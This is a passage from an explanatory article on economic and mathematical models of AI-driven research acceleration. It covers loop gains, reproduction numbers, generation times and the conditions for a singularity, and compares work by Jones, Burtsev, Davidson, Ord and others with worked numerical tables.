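The second case is a growth spurt. Suppose a training process uses 100 units of computing power, 50 on each of two steps, and AI can improve only the second. Making that step 10 times as efficient cuts the total to 55 units, and making it 100 times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5. Overall efficiency can never more than double, because the first step still uses 50 units. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second step raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but after the tenfold gain it adds only 0.09%. Progress stalls unless AI learns to improve the first step too.

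A spurt can also end because a step has little room left to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches half of the chip's theoretical maximum speed, it can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model, where each test is expensive. If the hard-to-check work is the bottleneck, estimates based on early measurements of AI's help with coding would overstate how long the acceleration can last.

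### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev starts by asking whether a path of AI progress is stable. If capability rises slightly above the path, AI helps research more, which tends to widen the gap. The extra progress also uses up some of the easier discoveries, which tends to narrow it. The reproduction number is the ratio of the first effect to the second, and the gap widens if this ratio exceeds 1.

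The reproduction number is χ·a/σ. The gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after checking, integration, training and release. The hardening rate, σ, is how fast research gets harder as capability advances. In the equation with λ and β both equal to 0.6 and s equal to 0.5, σ is β, or 0.6, and χ·a is λ·s, or 0.3, so the reproduction number is 0.5, the same as f.

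The fraction χ depends on both how good a laboratory's AI is and how the laboratory is run. It can be high at a laboratory with many human researchers if they quickly test and adopt the AI's ideas, and low at one that hands most of its research to AI if most of the output fails review. Two laboratories using the same model could therefore have different reproduction numbers, one above 1 and the other below 1.

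Unlike Jones, Burtsev lets the hardening rate increase without limit as a given approach to AI nears exhaustion. The reproduction number must eventually fall below 1 unless the feedback also strengthens without limit. In one simulation, it starts at 0.75 and rises as laboratories pass more of the AI's work on to the next system. It peaks at about 1.06 a fifth of the way to the limit and is back at 0.75 by halfway, where Burtsev places human-level AI. This brief period just above 1 and the damped feedback before and after it together bring human-level AI forward from year 24 to year 13 and superintelligence from year 96 to year 25. In the most extreme simulation, superintelligence arrives less than six months after human-level AI. The settings in all of Burtsev's simulations are illustrative. A scientific breakthrough that opened up a new approach could move the limit outward and start another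 period of self-amplification.

Laboratories also learn from one another by reading papers, hiring each other's staff and using the same tools. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, so the gains from any improvement would fade if either worked alone. Suppose each also gains 0.4% from every 1% improvement at the other. If both improve by 1%, each improves by another 1.1% in the next round, 0.7% from its own work and 0.4% from its rival's. The pair's combined reproduction number is 1.1, so the gains grow from round to round. If the transfer were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the combined number would be 0.9 and the gains would fade.

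Burtsev compares three such networks. Laboratories that keep most results to themselves take 6.1 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. An open network takes 2.8 years, even with 20% less research effort and with each laboratory's own feedback below 1. Rival blocs that spend 20% more than the baseline but are slow to share results reach human-level AI first, then take about 4.5 years to reach superintelligence. These figures also depend on the model's settings. Whatever the settings, a measurement made inside one company can miss the feedback that passes through its competitors, so a figure below 1 there does not rule out a figure above 1 for the industry.

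### Software, chips and the rest of the economy

Research fields can reinforce each other. Better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Davidson and colleagues model a network of research sectors, each with its own diminishing returns, and add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. The outcome depends only on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records how strongly each part of the network affects every other part.

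For example, suppose that, after allowing for diminishing returns, a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.5% in software and 0.4% in chips, while a 1% improvement in chips leads to 0.6% in software and 0.3% in chips. If software improves by 3% and chips by 2%, the next round improves software by 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.7% and chips by 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.8%. Both gains are 0.9 times those of the previous round. This common factor is the eigenvalue, and it plays the same role as f in a single loop.

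An improvement in other proportions approaches the 3-to-2 mix within a few rounds and then shrinks by the same factor. The table shows the effects, in per cent, of a 1% improvement in software alone, first with the original links and then with one link changed so that a 1% improvement in software brings a 0.8% improvement in chips instead of 0.4%. This change raises the largest eigenvalue to 1.1.

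| Round of feedback | Software, eigenvalue 0.9 | Chips, eigenvalue 0.9 | Software, eigenvalue 1.1 | Chips, eigenvalue 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial push | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Eventual total | 6.4 | 3.6 | no limit | no limit |

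Without links to chips, the software push would have ended at 2%. The links more than triple that total, and strengthening one of them makes it grow without limit. Software's effect on software stays at 0.5 throughout, and chips' effect on chips stays at 0.3, so an economist who studied software alone would conclude that the feedback was far too weak to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues adopt this condition when they add money to their own model. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data that make AI still more capable. This loop can sustain an acceleration even if research into algorithms contributes nothing. The money can be a single company's revenue, in which case the loop is already running, or the income of the whole economy.

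Davidson and colleagues find that growth in the whole economy becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps speeding up, once machines take over 13% of the tasks that people do in every sector. Taking over 8% doubles growth, and another five percentage points remove the limit on growth, because a geometric sum rises steeply as it nears the threshold.

A simplified economy with one kind of technology shows how such a small share could be enough. As in Solow's model, 1% more capital directly raises output by a third of a per cent. Suppose machines can also do a quarter of people's tasks in both production and research. The extra capital then does some of the work that labour used to do, which raises output by another sixth of a per cent (a quarter of the remaining two thirds). It also adds 0.25% to research effort, which raises technology and output by another 0.5% if r is 2. Together, the three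 effects raise output by 1%. If people save a constant share of their income, 1% more output eventually builds 1% more capital, so the loop gain is 1 and balanced growth is impossible.

A higher return to research, r, lowers the threshold further. In this simplified economy, r would have to be about 4.5 to bring the threshold down to 13%. Davidson and colleagues give each research sector its own return, based on historical estimates, and the return to chip research is much higher than most. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in producing ordinary goods.

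### The six-year simulation

In their best-known result, Davidson and colleagues simulate an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. The model reaches a singularity within six years. They calibrated it to recent trends in AI, including computing power that has doubled every seven months and better algorithms that have cut the computing needed for a given result by about two thirds a year.

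The result assumes that software research is already fully automated, and does not predict when that will happen. It also combines tasks using the Cobb–Douglas rule, under which 1% more work on the automated tasks always raises output by the same percentage, however lopsided the mix of machine and human work becomes. Tasks that only people can do therefore never become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues call the simulation an illustrative, back-of-the-envelope exercise that leaves bottlenecks out. They also warn that an economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity. The six-year figure is best read as showing how fast the loops could run if nothing slowed them down.

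The three models have the same threshold, but this is weak evidence that AI will cross it. They share much of their mathematics, and Basil Halperin is an author of two of them. A loop in which each round is larger than the last will grow whichever notation is used. The models differ more in how they account for the possibility that the rounds get weaker.

### When the gains weaken

The main objection to all these sums is that f, the loop gain, may not stay constant. Suppose a 10% push starts with a loop gain of 1.2, and the loop gain falls by 0.1 every round. The next rounds add 12%, 13.2%, 13.2%, 11.9%, 9.5% and 6.7%, and later rounds soon shrink to almost nothing. The total, including the initial push, is about 84%. If the loop gain had stayed at 1.2, the total would have grown without limit. The two processes are hard to tell apart for the first three rounds.

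A loop can weaken because AI runs short of something it needs. Davidson and colleagues call it "endogenous dampening" when adding AI workers makes each further one less valuable. If every research project also needs human judgement or an experiment on a large cluster of chips, the thousandth AI researcher spends most of its time waiting for these. Each further 1% rise in AI labour then adds less to research effort, so s falls towards zero.

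Cunningham and colleagues allow for shortages of human labour, data, and the chips used to run experiments, train models and run AI researchers. Their condition for acceleration stays the same, but any of these shortages can lower the elasticities in it. They do not specify a formula for how people, AI and chips combine, because nobody understands the returns to intelligence well enough. This makes their model hard to refute, but it also means the model cannot predict how long an acceleration would last. Tracking that would require measuring the elasticities repeatedly as they changed.

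They give one stark example of how training chips could become a bottleneck. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that progress in algorithms has mostly helped large training runs. In the extreme case, better algorithms might help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run. If a laboratory's chips could exploit algorithms up to a level of 100, improving them from 50 to 100 would double AI capabilities, but further improvement would do nothing until the laboratory bought more chips. The loop would then stop, no matter how many AI researchers were working. But the historical pattern may have another explanation. Laboratories expected to have more chips every year, so they had every reason to look for algorithms that worked well at large scale. If the supply of chips had been fixed, they might have looked for and found a different kind of algorithm.

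The return to research, r, could fall as well. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling every input to a factory at least doubles its output, because the owner can build a second factory just like the first. But a second research team that makes the same discoveries as the first adds almost nothing. Jones's λ accounts for some of this duplication, but it is constant, which implies that the loss is equally severe at every scale. The loss could become much worse in a laboratory that grows from a thousand researchers to the equivalent of a billion, and λ, r and f would then all fall.

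In Burtsev's model, feedback normally weakens over time because research always gets harder as an approach nears exhaustion. The fraction of AI's work that reaches the next system may also fall as AI produces more than people and machines can check. Burtsev treats a shortage of chips and power separately, as a cap on which systems a laboratory can run, which doesn't change the reproduction number. In these scenarios, superintelligence needs 100 times the computing power of human-level AI, and the available computing power grows about 28% a year. If eight times the computing power needed for human-level AI is available when software first reaches that level, the cap causes no delay. With twice the amount needed, the cap delays superintelligence, and with three quarters, it delays human-level AI too. A laboratory with strong feedback could then have designs for systems that it lacks the chips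 to run.

In a note published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill list ways an acceleration could fizzle out. The list includes data and experiments, two concerns also raised in papers Cunningham co-authored. They do not find the evidence for any item on the list overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks need not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Each newly automated task removes a possible bottleneck, which can offset the falling value of additional AI labour. In Aghion and colleagues' model of gradual automation, the list of human tasks shrinks at a steady rate regardless of AI progress. If better AI shortens the list instead, the feedback returns. For example, if each 1% rise in A removes 0.5% of the remaining human tasks, the same people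 can put about 0.5% more effort into each task that is left, and s is again 0.5 despite the bottleneck.

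## How long each round of feedback takes

The loop gain, f, measures how large each round of feedback is relative to the one before, but not how long each round takes. Calculating the date of a singularity requires a second geometric sum, which adds up the durations of the rounds instead of their gains.

### Adding up the times

Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs run on those computers, so they then work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three months, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so in this model computer speed becomes infinite at that point, which is called a singularity.

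*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives this example as a simple version of a model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, whose original also includes money. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when only people do the research, and that the rate of decline rises in proportion to the size of the research community as AI researchers join. The calculation starts when $100 million buys machines equal to the whole community of computer scientists. If $10 million a year is then spent on more machines, the model reaches infinity in about 11 years. With ten times that spending it takes under five years, and with a tenth of it about 21. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that date, but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

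In general, if the first doubling takes T years and each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, the total is T/(1 − q) when q is below 1. Jones's equation gives a value for q. With outside inputs fixed, it makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λs−β). Since f = λs/β, the exponent equals −β(1 − f), and each doubling of A takes

2^(β(1−f))

times as long as the last. If λ is 0.8, β is 0.4 and s is 1, then f is 2 and each doubling takes 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76, times as long as the last. A first doubling of one year then implies a singularity after 1/(1 − 0.76), or about 4.1 years.

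The table keeps β at 0.4 and the first doubling at one year, and varies f.

| Loop gain, f | Total response to a 1% push | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.15 | 20 years | no limit |
| 1 | no limit | 1 | 10 years | no limit |
| 1.5 | no limit | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 2 | no limit | 0.76 | 3.9 years | 4.1 years |

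Feedback fades if the gains add up to a finite total, but the model explodes if the times do. The threshold for both sums is f = 1, where neither total is finite and growth is exponential.

Although f determines whether the model explodes, β also affects how soon. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, f is still 2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last and the singularity is 15 years away instead of four. Trammell and Korinek point out that historical data can reveal the ratio λ/β, but not whether both numbers are large or small. Two economists could therefore agree that an explosion will happen but disagree by a decade about when.

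### Rounds of finite length

In the example where f is 2, the twentieth doubling takes less than two days and the thirtieth less than three hours. It is hard to imagine a laboratory finding a better algorithm, testing it, training a new model and deploying it in that time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord objects that continuous equations leave out these delays, because they let every tiny improvement in AI speed up research immediately.

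Real feedback comes in rounds. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term also used in the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If a howling microphone is 30 metres from the loudspeaker, for example, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps. People rarely notice steps that short, but a round of AI research can take months or years.

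The next table shows how much this could matter. A starts at 1, and the table compares the continuous equation, with f at 2, to a version in which research proceeds in three-month rounds. In that version, the growth rate during each round depends only on how good AI was when the round began.

| Years | A, continuous equation | A, three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
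| 3 | 26 | 12 |
| 4 | 5,700 | 62 |
| 5 | infinite since year 4.1 | 1,500 |
| 6 | | 8.7 million |

For the first two years, the difference is too small to distinguish from measurement noise. By year four it is enormous. The three-month rounds remove the singularity, but growth is still super-exponential, and by year six A is nearly nine million times its starting level.

Ord proves that a process made of rounds can have a singularity only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, and the gains from those rounds add up without bound. If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at that date. If the second fails, A never passes some fixed level, however many rounds there are.

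A singularity requires both conditions. Suppose the rounds take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on. The rounds shrink towards zero length, but their total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A. This process does have a singularity, but it arrives after about 100 years, so passing Ord's test does not mean that anything dramatic will happen soon.

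The series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … also explains why dA/dt = A·log A produces super-exponential growth without a singularity. The growth rate rises in proportion to the number of doublings so far, so successive doublings take roughly 1, ½, ⅓, … of a year. About 83 doublings fit into the first five years and more than 12,000 into the first ten, but no finite period contains infinitely many. The roboticist Hans Moravec had come across nearly the same equation two decades earlier. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he found that squaring the logarithm produces a singularity, because the doublings then take roughly 1, ¼, ⅑, … of a year, and that series has a finite sum.

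In continuous equations, growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity occurs only under a narrow range of conditions. If each round of feedback has a minimum length, even one second, such growth is the normal result whenever the feedback strengthens as AI improves.

A falling doubling time is therefore not enough for a singularity. Suppose every round takes six months, and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from six months to three months, then six weeks and three weeks, but the laboratory still completes only two rounds a year.

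Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Replacing the light-based process that prints today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a fixed model, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so the gains would probably run out quickly. This is an engineering judgement that the theorem does not settle. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times. A minimum generation time of one day would rule out a singularity but still allow 365 rounds a year.

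Burtsev's model leads to a speed limit of a similar kind. When the reproduction number is above 1, any small lead over the expected path grows. More money, chips and researchers make the lead grow faster, but Burtsev shows that its growth rate cannot exceed

ln(reproduction number)/delay

where the delay is the time an improvement takes to come back as better research. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, which Burtsev assumes in the main scenarios, the limit is 0.81 a year. The lead can then grow at most 2.25-fold a year, which is two rounds of 1.5 each. Cutting the delay to three months raises the limit to about fivefold. A laboratory that already has plenty of resources therefore gains more from shortening its development cycle than from buying still more of them.

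### The time to train a new model

Many improvements to AI have no effect until a laboratory has trained a new model, which took about three months for a leading system in early 2025. Tom Davidson estimates how much this training time would slow an acceleration in AI progress in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

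A laboratory can shorten its training runs by giving up some improvement in the model. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Davidson's rough median estimate is that, once AI does all the research, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. To keep training time from slowing progress, the laboratory must also halve the length of its training runs, which takes a sixth doubling.

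With retraining included, each doubling of software takes 89% as long as the last instead of 87%, so the whole series of doublings takes about a fifth longer. The effect is larger in more extreme scenarios. If the pace would otherwise have doubled with every doubling of software, retraining makes the series take about 70% longer.

These figures assume that laboratories have been shortening their training runs as progress sped up, and that spreading a run over more chips makes it finish sooner. Davidson modelled a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while a training run still takes 100 days. In one case, the time to a singularity rises from 5 months to 16, or to 10 if the first run takes 30 days. Davidson concludes that the whole process is unlikely to take less than 10 months unless training runs have become shorter beforehand, or AI can improve a great deal without retraining,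 for example through better prompts and tools.

Retraining slows the explosion in these calculations but never prevents it, because the calculations assume that training time keeps shrinking. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum, in which case there would be no singularity.

### How much progress fits into a year

A laboratory may care more about what it could achieve in the next 12 months than about infinite growth. Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated this shorter-term progress in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with AI that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's stock of chips then stays fixed, and only its software improves.

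The simulation uses the rule for doubling times given above, except that f falls by the same amount with every doubling instead of staying constant as in Jones's equation. It reaches zero at a ceiling beyond which software cannot improve. Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from the following ranges.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
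| Loop gain at the start, f | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Immediate rise in the pace from 1% more AI labour | 0.15% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

At the median values, progress accelerates gently, with each doubling at first taking about 97% as long as the last. Once software has gone through a sixth of the doublings possible before the ceiling, f has fallen from 1.2 to 1, and progress starts to slow. Most of the extra speed comes from the initial jump, when the new AI researchers arrive.

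Davidson and Houlden put the chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year at 57%, and the chance of at least ten years at 18%. They assume that software has recently supplied half of all AI progress and chips the other half, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

The next table compares their results with a simple calculation in which the initial speed-up, drawn from the same range, never changes.

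| Progress | Simulation, within 1 year | Constant speed-up, within 1 year | Simulation, within 4 months | Constant speed-up, within 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 60% | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 17% | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, the two sets of figures are almost the same, so the simulation's best-known results depend heavily on how much AI speeds up research on the first day. Davidson and Houlden estimated that initial speed-up partly from a survey of only five AI researchers. Feedback makes a clearer difference over four months. Some runs have a short burst of very fast progress that no constant speed-up in the assumed range could match.

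The distance to the ceiling is even harder to estimate, and Davidson and Houlden call the uncertainty massive. They assume that training the first such AI takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a person uses to learn over a lifetime. They guess that the best possible methods could beat human learning by a factor of between 10,000 and 10 billion, because people see little data, much of it irrelevant, and brains have physical limits that computers do not share.

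Allowing for retraining hardly changes Davidson and Houlden's results. Letting AI's help build up over five years, as the company adds chips, raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year to 32%, presumably because this version starts with a higher loop gain and a more distant ceiling. The main simulation keeps the number of chips fixed, which probably makes its estimates too low, since a real company would keep buying them. Two other assumptions may make the estimates too high. The model includes no pauses for people to check the AI's work, and it uses the Cobb–Douglas rule, under which a shortage of computing power for experiments never halts progress. Davidson and Houlden put little faith in the exact numbers, but they conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as before and might be ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without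 a major change in how AI works.

### Ceilings and phases

A process that approaches a ceiling usually follows an S-curve, which gets steeper at first and then flattens. The standard example is logistic growth, dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, its percentage growth rate is only 1% lower than it would be without a ceiling. When A is half of K, the rate is 50% lower. Early measurements are therefore almost useless for estimating the ceiling. Super-exponential growth can flatten in the same way.

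An intelligence explosion could stall before it reaches the greatest intelligence that physics allows. Ord points out that silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data each have their own limits, any of which could stop it. Explosions that start from different kinds of AI might therefore end at very different levels.

A minimum time per round limits how fast AI improves, but not how good it can eventually become. Suppose every round improves AI by 10%. The first round takes a year, and each later round takes 10% less time than the one before. The times add up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten years, so without a minimum there would be a singularity after ten years. Now suppose no round can take less than a week. The rounds reach that length after about 9.8 years, when AI is 37 times as good as at the start. From then on it improves by 10% a week. After ten years it is only about 90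 times as good as at the start, but it is improving roughly 140-fold a year.

Ord thinks a real explosion might go through phases like these. At first people do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When the rounds cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster pace set by machines. Finally AI approaches a ceiling and progress slows. Someone who fitted an equation to the second phase alone might predict a singularity that never comes. The fast exponential phase happens only if the rounds reach their minimum length before AI gets close to its ceiling.

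AI could also greatly speed up research without changing the shape of the curve. If it made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stayed constant, A(t) would become A(10t), and exponential growth would remain exponential. But each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace, which Ord thinks would be enough to introduce many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion.

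## Predictions on which the models differ

A laboratory that made ten years of progress in one year could be in a feedback loop that will fade or in one that will explode. The models' predictions differ more clearly when the inputs to research change. Two such changes are an input freeze, in which a laboratory's staff and chips stop growing, and a lasting rise, in which it adds staff and chips once and keeps them.

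The table gives the predictions for both changes and for a growing AI share of research. In the table, f and β are constant, except where AI's share changes f.

| Model | Outside inputs stop growing | Research effort rises once and stays up | AI's share of research grows | Trend while outside inputs grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing inputs alone (f = 0) | Percentage growth starts to fall at once and heads towards zero. | AI ends up a fixed percentage better than it would have been. Growth returns to its old rate. | The model leaves this out. If better AI adds to research effort, f is no longer 0. | A straight line on a logarithmic chart. |
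| Feedback with f below 1 | Growth also falls towards zero, but more slowly for the same β. | Growth again returns to its old rate, but the eventual gain is about 1/(1 − f) times as large. | Growth climbs towards a higher constant rate, as long as f stays below 1. | A straight line, steeper than the same inputs would produce alone. It bends upwards while f is rising. |
| True compounding (f = 1) | Growth continues at the same rate. | Growth is faster for good, so the gap over the old path widens without limit. | f passes 1, and growth starts to speed up by itself. | The line bends upwards. It is straight only if outside inputs are fixed. |
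| Self-sustaining acceleration (f above 1) | Growth keeps speeding up. | The acceleration comes sooner. | The acceleration gets stronger. | The line bends upwards, at first very slightly if f is barely above 1. |

### The same line from different causes

Suppose four laboratories each have a return to research, r, of 1 and improve their algorithms 100% a year, continuously compounded. The first has no feedback and needs its outside inputs to grow 100% a year. The second has a loop gain of 0.5 and needs input growth of only 50%. The third has a loop gain of 0.9 and needs 10%, and the fourth has a loop gain of exactly 1 and fixed inputs. All four histories are the same straight line on a logarithmic chart, so even perfect data on the algorithms alone could not distinguish the laboratories.

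The table shows what happens in all four models if inputs are frozen, assuming that λ and β are both 1 and that A is 1 when the freeze begins.

| Loop gain, f | Growth per year after 1 year | Growth per year after 5 years | A after 6 months | A after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% | 1.50 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 29% | 1.56 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 91% | 67% | 1.63 | 58 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.65 | 148 |

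The differences are very large after five years, but after six months the fourth laboratory is only 10% ahead of the first. If a fifth laboratory, with f at 1.2, were also growing 100% a year when the freeze began, it would reach a singularity five years later, but its A after six months would be only 1.69.

The speed of the slowdown depends on β(1 − f), so it is not enough to determine f. If β were 0.1 instead of 1, a laboratory with no feedback would slow down exactly as the one with f at 0.9 does in the table. The direction of the change in growth is more informative, since growth falls after a freeze if f is below 1 and rises if f is above 1. A partial slowdown in outside inputs, such as a shortage of new chips, is harder to interpret, because halving their growth eventually halves the growth of A for any f below 1.

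Real trends can also look steady while the inputs behind them rise. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew a steady 35% a year for decades from the early 1970s. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) points out that by the end of that period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as at the start.

### Testing a lasting rise

Suppose instead that each of the four laboratories raises its outside inputs by 10%, on top of any growth already under way. Growth immediately rises from 100% to 110% a year in all four. The next table shows how far each laboratory then gets ahead of its old path.

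| Loop gain, f | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 5 years | Eventual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 19% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 47% | 159% |
| 1 | 11% | 65% | no limit |

Again, the first year reveals little, which limits what a laboratory could learn from a short experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power to learn how well one can substitute for the other. A cheaper version is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Either study would measure the immediate effect of extra effort, which in this example is the same for every value of f.

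US income data allow a much longer version of the test. Jones imagined an economist in 1929 fitting a straight line to the logarithm of income per person since 1880. Extended to 1987, the line would have missed that year's income by only about 5%. Romer's equation implies that income should have risen well above the line as research effort grew.

Even a century of data leaves a wide margin of error. US growth averaged 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.91% from 1950 to 1987, but the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. The interval included a doubling of the growth rate but not the fivefold rise that Romer's equation implied. A test for AI would be much harder if f were close to 1.

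### Fast progress and strong feedback

AI's share of research is now growing, so f is probably changing while people try to measure it. An upward bend in the trend could mean that f has passed 1, that growth is rising towards a new constant rate with f still well below 1, or that outside inputs are growing faster than before.

Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. It is not sufficient because the first laboratory above progresses rapidly without any feedback. It is not necessary because feedback can sustain its own acceleration even when progress is slow. If AI improved only 20% a year, with f at 1.1, β at 0.5 and outside inputs fixed, it would be improving about 22% a year a decade later, a change hardly anyone would notice. Burtsev thinks a better sign of self-amplification would be each gain in AI's research ability becoming more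 effective at producing the next one.

### Units

The terms "exponential" and "super-exponential" describe percentage growth, which depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess progress, for example, is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds. The same problem affects AI as a whole. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers exponential growth in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. Capabilities might then grow linearly, exponentially or anything in between. If each further unit of capability needs ten times the effective compute, even rapid exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency produces only linear growth in capability.

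On some scales, ordinary progress produces a singularity. Suppose an AI fails at half its jobs, and its failure rate falls by ten percentage points a year. The average number of jobs per failure rises from 2 to 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10, and becomes infinite in the fifth year. Over the same period, the success rate rises in a straight line from 50% to 100%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the physics term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure.

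This matters for METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress. The time horizon is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Ord compares it to mean time between failures in engineering. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still be uncreative or unable to keep learning on the job. A longer time horizon also would not by itself shorten the rounds of AI research, because it measures the length of task an AI can handle rather than how fast the AI works.

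A change of units can therefore change whether growth is exponential or super-exponential, and whether returns are diminishing. Many changes of scale, including taking logarithms, do not affect whether AI reaches a singularity, because a quantity and its logarithm either both grow without limit or both stay finite. Switching from jobs per failure to the success rate removes any singularity, because the success rate cannot go above 100%.

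Changing the scale for AI capabilities in any way does not affect the loop gain, because the scale cancels out. The loop gain does depend on what economists measure at the start and end of the loop, which is usually algorithmic efficiency. Burtsev instead measures research ability by how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, holding prices and the quality standard constant. This works less well for tasks that no AI could do initially, because they have no initial cost to compare.

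Comparisons of dates do not depend on the scale used to measure AI capability, as long as the scale ranks better systems above worse ones. If AI reaches in one year a level that it would otherwise have reached in ten, this is true whether the level is measured in Elo points, odds or any other such scale. The results of the input freeze can also be stated in years. The laboratory with no feedback takes 6.4 years to reach the level it would have reached in two years without the freeze. A laboratory with f at 0.5 takes 3.4 years, and one with f at 0.9 takes 2.2.

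### Measuring only part of the curve

Measurements cover only existing levels of AI, and different curves can fit them. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to time-horizon data that METR had described as exponential, and found that its steepest point had already passed. They wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. Results from later AI models are a better test of the two curves than their fit to the old data.

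Ord argues more generally that whether a singularity occurs depends on how long AI takes to pass through levels nobody has observed, so local measurements cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the rest of the curve.

For example, suppose β is 1, outside inputs are fixed, and growth starts at 50% a year. If f is 0.9 until A has risen a thousandfold and 1.2 from then on, growth falls to 25% over the first 20 years, and careful measurements during that time would show feedback too weak to sustain itself. A singularity arrives 20 years after that. If f is 1.2 first and 0.9 afterwards, growth rises from 50% to about 200% a year in seven and a half years, then starts to fall, and there is no singularity.

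But the second case would still transform AI, because A rises a thousandfold before f drops below 1 and another thousandfold over the next five years. Cunningham and colleagues say that even a local self-sustaining acceleration "would be notable". For a government or a laboratory planning a few years ahead, whether the loop gain stays above 1 over the next thousandfold improvement matters more than what happens as A approaches infinity. Ord, too, treats a measured value above the threshold as some evidence for an explosion, and would also consider how that value has been changing and how far generation times can fall.

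### What to measure

Cunningham and colleagues multiply three links to get the loop gain, and these links are among the most useful quantities. The first is the return to research, which economists usually estimate by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, with each input weighted by its share of spending. This estimate is exact only on a balanced growth path, so it becomes less reliable when AI starts to change the pace of research.

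The response of research effort to AI capability is the hardest of the three to measure. A study of how much AI speeds up whole research projects would help if it compared a better model with a slightly worse one. Most studies compare working with AI to working without it, so they don't measure the effect of a small improvement in AI. It would also help if laboratories published the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, but economists would still need to know the value of better AI relative to more of the same AI.

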